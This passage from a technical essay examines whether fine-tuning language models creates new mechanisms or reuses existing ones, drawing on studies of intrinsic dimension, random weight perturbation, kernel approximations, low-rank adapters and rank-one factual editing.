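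In Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment, learning the related skill first also changed the models from the rising pattern of teaching to the falling pattern of elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. These patterns appeared in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, on both arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to the 208-bit update, which came from reinforcement learning.

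*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides independent support. It describes fine-tuning models to match terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs of disease, with their identifiers. Some of these pairs were latent in a model before training, meaning that the model had some information about them but did not reliably give the right code as its most probable answer. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how quickly a model learned a pair. The same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another, so the effect was not only due to some terms being easier. Because the codes are arbitrary, a model can't work them out by reasoning, so a head start must come from something it has stored.

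All of this strengthens the case for the first three steps. It does not settle the fourth, although the word "elicitation" suggests the use of an existing mechanism. EDL is calculated entirely from losses, which can fall in the same way whether training strengthens an existing mechanism or builds a small new one from existing parts.

### Short descriptions of new mechanisms

Here is a complete method for sorting a list: "Go through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Repeat until there is nothing to swap." *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which estimates how many bits it takes to describe machine learning methods, gives rates for English of 1 bit per character and 10 bits per word. The two sentences have 108 characters and 19 words, so they take 108 bits at the first rate and 190 at the second, both of which fit in 208 bits.

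In the programming language Python, the method looks like this:

```
for i in a:
 for j in range(len(a)-1):
  if a[j]>a[j+1]:a[j],a[j+1]=a[j+1],a[j]
```

As plain text, these three lines take 632 bits, though they would compress to much less. Calling Python's built-in sorting routine with `sorted(a)` is shorter, as the reuse argument would lead one to expect, but the difference between calling a routine and writing one is sometimes very small. With Python's mathematics library loaded, the 13-character call `math.gcd(a,b)` uses an existing routine to find the largest number that divides both a and b. The line `while b:a,b=b,a%b` calculates the same number from scratch using Euclid's algorithm, in 17 characters, or 136 bits without compression. If we knew only that a colleague had added about 20 characters to a program, we could not tell whether the new line called an existing routine or contained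 a new one.

A defender of the fourth step could object that Euclid's method is short only because Python already provides division, repetition and variables. That is true, and a pretrained model would provide the parts for a new mechanism in the same way. In the earlier example with the author of *Great Expectations*, all that the model lacked was a path from one existing mechanism to another. Suppose a model has 1,000 such mechanisms. Choosing which one should pass its result to which other takes

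log₂(1,000 × 999) ≈ 20 bits

so 208 bits would be enough to specify ten new connections. This assumes a convenient code for naming mechanisms, which real weights do not provide, and an update restricted to a few fixed directions may be unable to make a particular connection. The calculation shows only that the number of bits doesn't rule new connections out.

The number of bits also doesn't show where in the network the weights changed. Alice's message to Bob determines every weight in the fine-tuned model, but its length is a sum of losses and would be the same whether the changes were in the first layer or the last. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared their programs with an earlier method that trains only the model's output layer. On GSM8K, that method gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. So an update to a single part of the network can take many bits, and a short program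 can change weights throughout the network.

The team originally planned to track how a model's features changed during fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which split the model's activations into features that researchers can try to interpret. But sparse autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint found vastly different features, and the team gave up on the approach after some months. Program length avoids this difficulty because it requires no account of the model's internals, but for the same reason it cannot settle a question about those internals.

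Prompts make a better case for the fourth step than the size of an update does. A prompt changes no weights, so a base model that solves a problem when given the right prompt must already have every mechanism it uses. The script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program for Olmo3-32B is a prompting program, that leaves only about 650 bits for the compressed prompt, which was enough to bring out a great deal of mathematical ability. This is evidence only about the prompted base model. A fine-tuned model might get the same answers in a different way, and on Olmo3-7B the programs that trained the model reached higher scores than prompts could.

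### The reply from broad knowledge

A defender of the argument can accept that short new mechanisms are possible and still doubt that they explain much. Sorting and finding common divisors take only a line or two of code because they need almost no knowledge of the world. Solving word problems, translating into French and recognising paraphrases depend on thousands of facts about words and things, too many to fit in any mechanism that a 208-bit update could describe from scratch. Morris and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their result.

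The defender can add that training does not find every short program. In the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a two-layer model completely failed to learn multiplication under standard training, although the method taught in schools takes only a few sentences to explain. So even when a new mechanism would fit in a small update, fine-tuning may be more likely to strengthen something the model can already do. But with one addition to the training objective, the same model reached 99% accuracy and developed an organised way of storing partial products and retrieving them later, so the obstacle had been the training signal rather than the length of the description. The experiment involved training a small model rather than making a tiny update to a large one, so it doesn't show which outcome is more common in fine-tuning.

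The reply from broad knowledge is a convincing argument for information reuse. If a task needs thousands of facts and the update has room for about twenty, the fine-tuned model must get nearly all of them from its original weights. The reply also gives some support to component reuse in the parts of the model that hold knowledge. The update is much too small to contain replacements for the components that store and retrieve those facts, so the model likely still relies on many of them.

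The argument does not extend to reweighting, the claim that fine-tuning forms no new mechanism. A new connection between two old mechanisms, or a short procedure for choosing when to use them, needs no new facts. The 208 bits limit how complicated such an addition can be, given what the base model already contains, but do not rule one out.

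## The rival explanation: good solutions are common near pretrained weights

Training in a few hundred random directions may succeed simply because good solutions fill much of the space around the pretrained weights. This geometric explanation depends on how the loss changes with the weights and where training starts. It doesn't involve attention heads, circuits or any other mechanism inside the model.

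### Steep directions and flat ones

Suppose the loss depends on only k directions in the space of all the weights:

loss = ½ λ (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₖ²)

Here x₁ is the distance from the best value along the first steep direction, x₂ is the distance along the second, and so on, and λ sets the steepness. Moving the weights in any other direction does not change the loss.

As in the toy problem with ten sums, reaching the exact minimum takes k random directions. With fewer directions, d, training can remove d/k of the excess loss on average. If k is 200, training along 180 random directions removes about 90% of it, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion.

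The calculation is the same whether the 200 steep directions set the strengths of 200 existing mechanisms or together assemble a new circuit.

Cheng and colleagues tested this case numerically with 128 steep directions. In spaces of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 dimensions, half of their trials succeeded with between 114 and 115 random directions. The theory predicts 115.2, which is 90% of 128.

Random directions work far less well when the solutions form a small, round target. For a ball of radius r at distance R from the starting point, in a space of D dimensions, the number needed is roughly

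d ≈ D × (1 − r²/R²)

Training RoBERTa-Large to recognise paraphrases needed about 200 random directions. If the weights that do this well formed a ball whose radius was half the distance from its centre to the pretrained weights, training would have needed about 266 million. The good weights must therefore form a region that extends very far in almost every direction.

### Distance and orientation

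Larsen and colleagues worked out when a random subspace will meet a region of low loss. They project the region onto a sphere around the starting weights, as if mapping what an observer there would see in the sky. They then measure how widely this image spreads, using a quantity called the Gaussian width, w. The squared width acts like a dimension, and the threshold is

d = D − w²

Training almost always fails with fewer directions than this, and with more it can almost always reach a solution. Larsen and colleagues compare the problem to looking in a random direction at night and hoping to see the moon. The closer the observer is to the moon, the more of the sky it fills and the more likely the observer is to see it.

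To test the effect of distance, they trained all the weights of small image classifiers for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting training to a random subspace. The longer this preliminary training lasted, the fewer directions they needed afterwards to reach high target accuracies. Pretraining may lower a language model's intrinsic dimension in the same way, by moving the weights closer to good solutions. The comparison is loose, though, because the image classifiers were first trained on the task itself.

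For a loss with different steepness in different directions, Larsen and colleagues' theory gives a cautious estimate of the threshold:

d ≈ sum over all directions of λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε)

R is the distance to the minimum, λᵢ is the steepness in direction i, and ε is the excess loss the experimenter will accept. A very steep direction adds almost 1 to the total, and a flat one adds almost nothing. If λᵢR² is 18 times ε in 100 directions and the rest are flat, each of the 100 adds 0.9, so training needs about 90 random directions. Starting from half the distance cuts λᵢR² to a quarter and lowers the total to about 69, even though the same 100 directions still matter.

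Cheng and colleagues added a third factor, the orientation of the path from the starting weights to the solution. A model has almost nothing left to fix if its remaining distance lies mostly along flat directions, but may need many more random directions if the same distance lies along steep ones. In their synthetic examples, changing only the orientation changed the number of random directions required by a factor of up to 37. Their formula for this effect had a median error of 0.45%, and it was accurate to within 1% for loss shapes measured in small trained image networks. However, in those tests they solved the simplified quadratic problem exactly instead of training the networks.

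The number of directions needed in actual training also depends on the optimiser. On one small image network, switching from AdamW to gradient descent with momentum raised that number by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

In their only language-model experiment, they fine-tuned bert-tiny, a pretrained model with 4.4 million parameters, to judge whether film reviews are favourable. They froze the part that represents individual words, leaving 413,314 parameters to adjust. Half the training runs reached the target loss with 1,792 or 2,560 directions, depending on how the directions were generated. That is 0.43% or 0.62% of the adjustable parameters, compared with 14% to 32% for two small image networks trained from scratch.

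Cheng and colleagues caution that this comparison was not controlled and that one tiny model is a poor guide to large ones. They did not measure the shape of bert-tiny's loss, so the experiment doesn't test their formula on a language model. They also did not train bert-tiny from random weights, which would have shown how much of the saving came from pretraining.

### Guessing 5,000 times

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied the neighbourhood of pretrained weights without any training at all. They added a small random number to every weight of a model and tested the result. They define solution density as the probability that such a change improves the score by at least a margin m:

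δ(m) = probability that score(θ + random change) ≥ score(θ) + m

The random numbers added to the pretrained weights θ had a standard deviation of 0.001. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, density, the share of random changes that did at least as well as the original model, rose steadily with size. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

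A random change with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time because scores vary by chance. Much of the rise in these percentages may therefore occur because random changes harm larger models less. But the share of changes that improved accuracy by five points also rose with size, and chance is less likely to explain that.

Gan and Isola also asked whether the same changes help with every task. They ranked 500 random changes on seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Agreement fell as models grew, and they conclude that large models are surrounded by specialists, which improve on one task and get worse at others. Luck could account for part of this trend too. Scores varied less in the larger models, so chance would have had more influence on the rankings. That would lower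 agreement, because luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another.

They then turned guessing into a training method, RandOpt. It makes 5,000 random changes, scores each on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. On a new question, the 50 models vote. Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, using the same amount of computation for training. These are some of the accuracies they report:

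| Model and task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 87.1% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, chemical reactions | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Olmo3-7B base model, programming | 29.1% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 40.5% |

RandOpt won on most tasks, but the comparison favours it because it takes a vote over 50 answers per question, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave one. With voting, those models reached about 79% on Countdown, which cut RandOpt's lead from 16 points to about 6. RandOpt's single best guess did much worse than the vote, but Gan and Isola compressed most of the vote's benefit into one model by fine-tuning it on answers from the 50. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that model scored 84.3% on GSM8K.

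Guessing failed completely with models that had not been pretrained, and it gave the smallest models little or no benefit. The gains also levelled off with larger models and more guesses. Gan and Isola leave open whether the method could teach a model dramatically new skills, which might require weights too far from the pretrained ones to find by guessing.

### How much of the gain was formatting?

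Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's 86.7% score on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The checker accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker. On 19.0% of all questions, the original model had already found the right number but presented it in the wrong format. On another 12.3%, the original model had the wrong number and RandOpt got it right. Formatting therefore accounts for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

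These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, well below the 79.8% in the paper's main results. The paper does not explain the difference. Gan and Isola call the 12.3% a "reasoning thicket", but it includes questions that the original model might have got right with a vote over 50 of its own answers.

The follow-up paper *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by reproducing RandOpt's gains and then looking for simpler ways to get them. Randomly changing one layer of Olmo3-7B-Instruct recovered much of the gain on Countdown, and changing any single component within the first layer recovered at least 85% of it. The location of the random change hardly mattered, so a successful change in one place is not evidence that a mechanism for the task is located there.

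Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For each version of the model, they drew a random number for every token and added it to that token's logit throughout every answer. One version might be slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "therefore", for example. As in RandOpt, they kept the 50 best versions and combined their answers by vote.

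On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, changing the logits raised Olmo3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of guesses and 80.7% with five times as many. Sampling 50 answers from the original model and taking a vote gave 77.7%. Changing logits and changing weights gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was clearly better in three of the other six.

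Small changes to the model's choice of words, followed by a vote, were enough to produce gains the same size as RandOpt's. This weakens the claim that RandOpt works by finding specialists among the nearby weights. It is also good evidence for reuse, as successful prompting is, because the weights never changed. The models with altered weights might have reached their answers differently, but a new mechanism isn't needed to explain their scores. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and they accept that the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights may still contain useful structure.

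### Cheap search and reuse can go together

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a network small enough for its behaviour to be plotted. It sees the start of a curve and predicts the next value, then the next, until it has drawn the rest. They made 1,000 random changes to its weights and looked for versions that could continue a straight line. They did this after three kinds of pretraining:

- **None.** Small random changes barely affected the shape of the predictions, and none came close to the line.
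- **Varied curves**, including straight lines, sine waves, square waves and sawtooth waves. The changed networks drew many different continuations, all resembling curves from pretraining, and some followed the line well. Gan and Isola call this a thicket.
- **Straight lines only.** The original network was already almost perfect, so guessing could not improve it. They call this a plateau.

After varied pretraining, random guessing works because the network has learned several kinds of curve. The start of a curve doesn't always show which kind it is, and the original network often continues it as the wrong one. A random change to the weights can make the network favour straight lines. Good solutions are common here because of what the network learned in pretraining, so the success of random guessing is compatible with reuse and in this case depends on it.

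The experiment shows less about mechanisms, because Gan and Isola plotted the network's outputs but did not examine its internal components. The network might have separate mechanisms for lines and waves, with the random change strengthening one of them, or it might equally have a single flexible mechanism that behaves differently after the change. For large models, they describe their results as consistent with the view that fine-tuning selects or sharpens latent skills, so they do not present the abundance of good solutions as an alternative to reuse.

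### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

If an update is small enough, its effect on the model's output is approximately linear:

f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · Δ

Here f is one of the model's outputs for the text x, such as how much higher it scores "great" than "terrible" after a film review. Δ is the update to the weights, and the gradient, ∇f, lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The predicted change in the output is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its sensitivity.

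Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how well this describes real fine-tuning. Their account has two conditions. The linear approximation must hold, and the sensitivities must stay roughly the same throughout training. When both are true, the effect of training on one text x′ on the model's answer to another text x depends on a single number, the kernel:

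K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

The kernel value for two reviews is large when the model's outputs on them are sensitive to the same weights in the same way. Training the model to classify one review as favourable will then also change its answer about the other. The pretrained weights determine every kernel value before fine-tuning begins, and training only sets how much each example counts.

This view also explains why random subspaces work. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, projecting vectors onto enough random directions hardly changes their dot products. Kernel values are dot products, so they stay nearly the same, and training proceeds much as it would if every weight could change. The number of directions needed depends mainly on the number of examples and the precision required, and hardly at all on the size of the model.

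Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per answer. On 12 of them, a predictor built from the kernel alone did about as well as fine-tuning. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 73.4 with 16 examples per answer, compared with 73.9 for fine-tuning. Both conditions held consistently on eight of the 14 tasks. The test for linearity was lenient, because the linear approximation only had to reproduce half of fine-tuning's improvement.

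The approximation worked best when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. Without such a prompt, the kernel fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap was otherwise about 3. It also failed on sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, scoring 56.0% with 16 examples per answer while fine-tuning scored 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning will be linear in very wide networks, but their proof assumes that the network could already do the task perfectly with the right prompt.

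### A precise but weak form of reuse

When both conditions hold, the pretrained weights limit what fine-tuning can do. If the base model's sensitivities are identical for two texts, fine-tuning must change its answers to both by the same amount, so it can't teach the model a distinction that those sensitivities don't already reflect.

But an output can be sensitive to a connection even if the model has no mechanism that uses it. The connection can have a strength of zero and never have carried a signal. In the earlier example, the link between the author and birthplace mechanisms is missing, but the model's answer is already sensitive to that link if the birthplace mechanism responds even slightly to a faint signal. Adding the link could then count as linear fine-tuning, although it creates a two-step computation the model had never performed.

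Mathematicians first developed the theory for extremely wide networks with random starting weights, and proved that such networks also satisfy both conditions during training. Those networks have no learned mechanisms to reuse, so linear behaviour alone is not evidence that fine-tuning reuses them.

The approximation does exclude some new mechanisms. Suppose a computation requires two new links in a row, both starting at zero strength. The output depends on the product of the two strengths, so strengthening either link alone has no effect. The output's sensitivity to each link is therefore zero at the start, and the linear formula predicts no change however much both links grow. If a fine-tuned model's improvement is linear, it can't come from a circuit built this way.

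The linear approximation gets worse as updates get larger. Dufour and colleagues tested it on cases where a random change to Olmo3-7B-Instruct's weights altered its choice of next token. The approximation reproduced 89.7% of these altered choices at a noise scale of 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and only 25.3% at 0.006. RandOpt used scales from 0.001 to 0.003, so its larger changes were well outside the range where the approximation is reliable. Fine-tuning changes weights in chosen directions, not random ones, so these percentages do not directly apply to it.

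Training can also leave the linear range unnecessarily. When sorting news articles by topic, the kernel predictor did nearly as well as fine-tuning, which suggests a nearly linear solution existed. But the best-scoring fine-tuning runs used larger steps, and with the Adam optimiser they did not behave linearly. Fine-tuning may therefore not find a simple solution close to the pretrained weights, even if one exists.

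### What each reading predicts

Most of the evidence from counting parameters fits both readings of a small update.

| Observation | If a mechanism already exists | If good solutions are common |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred random directions are enough | Expected | Expected |
| The number falls with more pretraining and larger models | Expected | Expected if solutions become closer or more common |
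| Four trained numbers let a random network balance a pendulum | Not expected | Expected for an easy task |
| Very different updates work about equally well | Possible if all of them activate the same mechanism | Expected |
| The frozen model does as well with a good prompt or altered logits | Expected | No prediction |
| The fine-tuned model relies on the same heads as the base model, in the same roles | Expected | No prediction |

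Ye and colleagues' comparison of two rank-one updates supports the fourth observation, which slightly favours the view that good solutions are common near the pretrained weights. But the updates could still work through existing mechanisms, because two updates that don't resemble each other might turn on the same circuit.

Only the last two observations bear directly on mechanisms, and neither involves counting parameters. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by fine-tuning one base model in several unrelated random subspaces and then copying activations between the resulting models. If all the models depended on the same heads, and those heads had the same roles in the base model, the different updates would probably be turning on the same existing mechanism. If the models used different components, their low intrinsic dimension would reflect the number of available solutions,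 some of which might involve mechanisms the base model never had.

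## Small updates that create new functions

A small update can create a new function, and a 3 by 3 matrix is enough to demonstrate this. The low intrinsic dimensionality of fine-tuning therefore does not prove that fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms.

### Two updates of the same size

A matrix with 3, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else triples the first number of its input, leaves the second unchanged and replaces the third with 0. Adding 2 to the second diagonal entry strengthens the effect of a number that already influenced the output, while adding 2 to the third entry gives influence to a number that had none.

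| Matrix | Diagonal | Output for (0, 1, 0) | Output for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 added to the second entry | 3, 3, 0 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 added to the third entry | 3, 1, 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

Both updates have rank one, the same size and a single nonzero entry, so they take the same number of bits to describe. If training must get all nine entries right, it needs nine random directions in either case. To tell the updates apart, we have to compare each one with the matrix it modifies. LoRA-XS builds this comparison into its method. With two channels, it could make the first change but not the second, because it can neither read from nor write to the third direction.

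Real pretrained matrices rarely contain an exact zero, so a similar update to a real matrix could be described as strengthening an existing channel. If the third entry were 0.01, adding 2 would make that channel 201 times as strong. But a channel that weak may never have affected any of the model's answers, which would make it hard to call it an existing mechanism. The example shows that an update can do more than reweight what is already in a single matrix, but a new channel does nothing unless an earlier layer writes to it and a later one reads from it. The example also doesn't show that training creates such channels, though researchers have found new directions in some trained LoRA adapters.

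### A new feature in one step

The first step of training can open a new channel. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a two-layer network with random weights. Each neuron in the first layer responds to one random direction of the input, and the second layer takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with weights a. In their main case, the right answer depends on the input along only one direction, β. When the input has many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to β, so no neuron responds much to β.

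The first training step changes the first layer by approximately

constant × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ) × aᵀ

where each x is a training input and each y is its right answer. This is a rank-one matrix. Every neuron moves along the same direction, the sum in brackets, by an amount that depends on its weight in a. The reason is that the untrained network's output is close to zero, so its error on each example is roughly the answer itself. If answers tend to rise along β, the inputs with high answers pull the sum towards β, and the neurons begin to respond to it.

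How much this helps depends on the size of the step. After a small step, the network improves but still cannot beat the best linear predictor, even when Ba and colleagues refit the second layer on fresh data. For some targets, the network can beat that predictor if the step is large. In one example, the remaining error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples per input dimension grows. Refitting the second layer on the original random features could not achieve this. Ba and colleagues expect most targets to need more than one step.

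None of the three kinds of reuse applies here, because random weights contain no information about the target and the neurons had no role in the task beforehand. The update has rank one but still takes many numbers to specify. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the new direction takes 1,000 and refitting the second layer takes another 1,000.

### Learning what pretraining left out

Two other theoretical papers start from a network that has already learned something, which is closer to fine-tuning. Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, consider a two-layer network whose k neurons respond to the directions w₁ to wₖ. In the target network, each neuron also responds to a new direction, u:

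new wᵢ = wᵢ + ξ × cᵢ × u

Here cᵢ sets the sign of the change to neuron i, and ξ sets the overall size. The change has rank one, and u is perpendicular to every pretrained direction, so none of the original neurons responded to it. When the pretrained directions are also perpendicular to one another, the proof covers changes about as large as the original weights, well outside the range where fine-tuning is nearly linear. Ordinary gradient descent has a fixed chance of finding u from each random start, even though Dayi and Chen train only u and leave the signs at random values, many of them wrong.

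Information reuse largely holds in this case, since the target keeps all the pretrained directions and learning it from scratch can take far more steps. Component reuse is doubtful because the same neurons now also respond to something else, and reweighting does not hold. However, the proof starts the search outside the pretrained directions and keeps it there, so the search cannot reuse them. The proof shows that rank-one fine-tuning can learn a new feature, but not that it would do so if an old one were nearly good enough.

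*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) bears more directly on the falling intrinsic dimension of the RoBERTa checkpoints. The target function in its setup is the sum of several features. The pretrained network already has all but one of them, plus a spare neuron with tiny, random weights. During fine-tuning, the second layer adapts much faster than the first. In the limiting case the paper analyses, the spare neuron turns towards the missing feature while the other neurons keep their directions. Only one row of the first weight matrix changes direction, so this too is a rank-one change.

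The number of examples needed grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of features the network already has. The same number of examples is not enough when training starts from random weights, so pretraining reduces the number needed to learn a feature that it did not provide. The old features keep their roles, so information reuse and component reuse hold for the part of the task those features handle, and only the reweighting claim fails.

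Early in fine-tuning, the second layer changes the strengths of the old features to compensate for the missing one, and those strengths return to normal as the new feature develops. A researcher who inspected the network too soon would see mostly reweighting. The proof assumes perpendicular features and random, unstructured inputs, which are very different from language. Boursier and Flammarion also adjust all the weights instead of using an adapter, though they note that LoRA could also solve their task.

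### How much a low-rank adapter can build

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask what LoRA could do if training always found the best adapter. They take a frozen, fully connected network and a target network of the same width with no more layers. An adapter that makes the first behave exactly like the second exists whenever

rank ≥ width × (number of layers in the target / number of layers in the frozen network)

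The frozen network can have random weights. The theorem assumes that every layer gets an adapter, that the inputs stay within fixed limits and that certain weight matrices are invertible, which random ones almost always are. It also allows changes to the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

The proof uses those biases to keep every neuron in most layers active, so that these layers only multiply by their weight matrices. The low-rank changes then add up across layers, so four layers with rank-one adapters can correct a rank-four error in the product of their matrices. The result does not depend on what the frozen network used to compute, so all three kinds of reuse fail when that network is random.

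For a width of 4,096, a frozen network of 32 layers can imitate any one-layer target with adapters of rank 128. Rank one would be enough only if the frozen network had 4,096 layers for each layer of the target. For a one-layer target, those adapters would contain about 33.6 million trainable numbers, twice as many as the target's 16.8 million weights, and about the same ratio holds in general. The theorem therefore doesn't cover updates of a dozen parameters, and it covers rank one in networks of ordinary depth only if the target is already close to the frozen network.

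For transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, Zeng and Lee prove that an adapter of rank equal to half the model's width is enough to match a target model with the same number of layers. For GPT-3 that rank would be 6,144, which is also far above one. Their proof leaves out skip connections, which real transformers depend on to carry each layer's input around it to the next. Neither theorem shows that training would find the adapter.

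### Random transformers that can add

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave a two-layer transformer random weights and froze both layers, which contained 25.2 million parameters. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final activation into a choice of token. The accuracies below are medians over ten random starts, measured on problems outside the training data.

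| Task | Numbers trained at width 1,024 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199 | 203,776 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Find the value that followed a given marker | 626,688 | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 104,448 | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Judge whether brackets balance | 90,112 | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

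The first count appears to be too low. It matches a vocabulary of 97 tokens, and with 199 tokens it would be about 413,000. In every case, though, training changed a small fraction of the network.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network could already perform these tasks, and that training only had to find a suitable encoding for the inputs and outputs. A good argument for this is that an embedding table deals with each token separately, so it cannot add two numbers that arrive as two tokens, and the frozen layers have to combine them. In the marker task, the attention of the frozen heads even resembled that of induction heads.

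But the result depends heavily on the trained encoding. When training could change only the unembedding, accuracy on new problems of the first type was 0.4%, and none of the four tasks came close to a perfect score. Before training, no sequence of tokens would have made the network add, because its random embeddings never produced the activations that addition requires. By the standard set out earlier, a mechanism has to be a computation the base model actually carries out, so the untrained network had no mechanism for addition, although its layers were flexible enough to take part in many computations.

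Success across ten random starts supports this reading. If a wide random network can nearly always learn to add, the explanation is the architecture and the number of random features, and there is little reason to think any particular network contained a dormant adding circuit. The result does not count as information reuse, because the frozen weights contain nothing learned. It does not count as component reuse or reweighting either, because although the final network uses the same heads with the same weights, those heads had no earlier role in the task. Evidently a component can acquire a new function without any change to its own weights.

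This does not undermine the evidence from prompting, because a prompt's tokens keep their original embeddings. Trained embeddings can put the layers into states that no prompt would produce.

The random networks did much worse when the task required a lot of information. At width 128, they memorised 4.5% of 262,144 arbitrary associations, while fully trained networks memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trained parameters predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Random networks also struggled to imitate other small transformers with widths above about 16. These failures support the view that language tasks rely on stored information, which training the embeddings of a random network cannot easily supply.

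### Inserting a false fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that makes a real pretrained language model state a chosen falsehood, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model recalls facts. They disrupted the subject's name in a prompt with random noise, then restored one activation at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points, and most of this effect passed through the multilayer perceptrons. They suggest that these perceptrons store facts as key-value pairs. In their account, an activation that represents the subject acts as a key, k, and the weight matrix W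 turns it into a value, v, that contains the model's stored facts about the subject.

To insert a fact, they take the average key for the subject over a set of short texts. They then search for a value that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible. The last step is a formula, with no further training:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

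C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it reduces interference with other facts. The update has rank one. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the model retrieves the new value when it processes the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the search has to choose only the 1,600 numbers in v.

In a test with 7,500 false facts, the original GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one 22.2% of the time. After each edit, it did so 100% of the time with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. After the edit about Pierre Curie, the model wrote that he often worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

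The inserted fact is new, so information reuse fails for it. The model otherwise appears to use its existing process to recognise the name, look up a value and carry it to the end of the prompt. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) supports this, finding that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most of the shift to the new answer, in much the same pattern across models and editing methods. Component reuse therefore mostly holds. Whether the edit counts as reweighting depends on the definition, because it creates no mechanism with a new kind of function but adds a memory entry that changing the strength of the old entries could not have produced.

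Later work has weakened the claim that such an edit replaces a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit in one place doesn't show that the place is necessary, or even the best one to edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) identifies later attention heads that still bring in the original fact, and switching them off makes the new answer more likely. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a prompt prefix that brings back the original answers. In three models edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers, the prefix reduced the edit's contribution by 64–87%.

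Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, explain why the old facts survive. They trained one mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, on thousands of ROME edits. The mask removed 10% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix and made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of cases not used to train the mask. The edits seem to write such a strong signal that later attention heads concentrate on it and neglect the original fact. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. So the edit uses the existing recall process but activates it much more strongly than an ordinary fact does.

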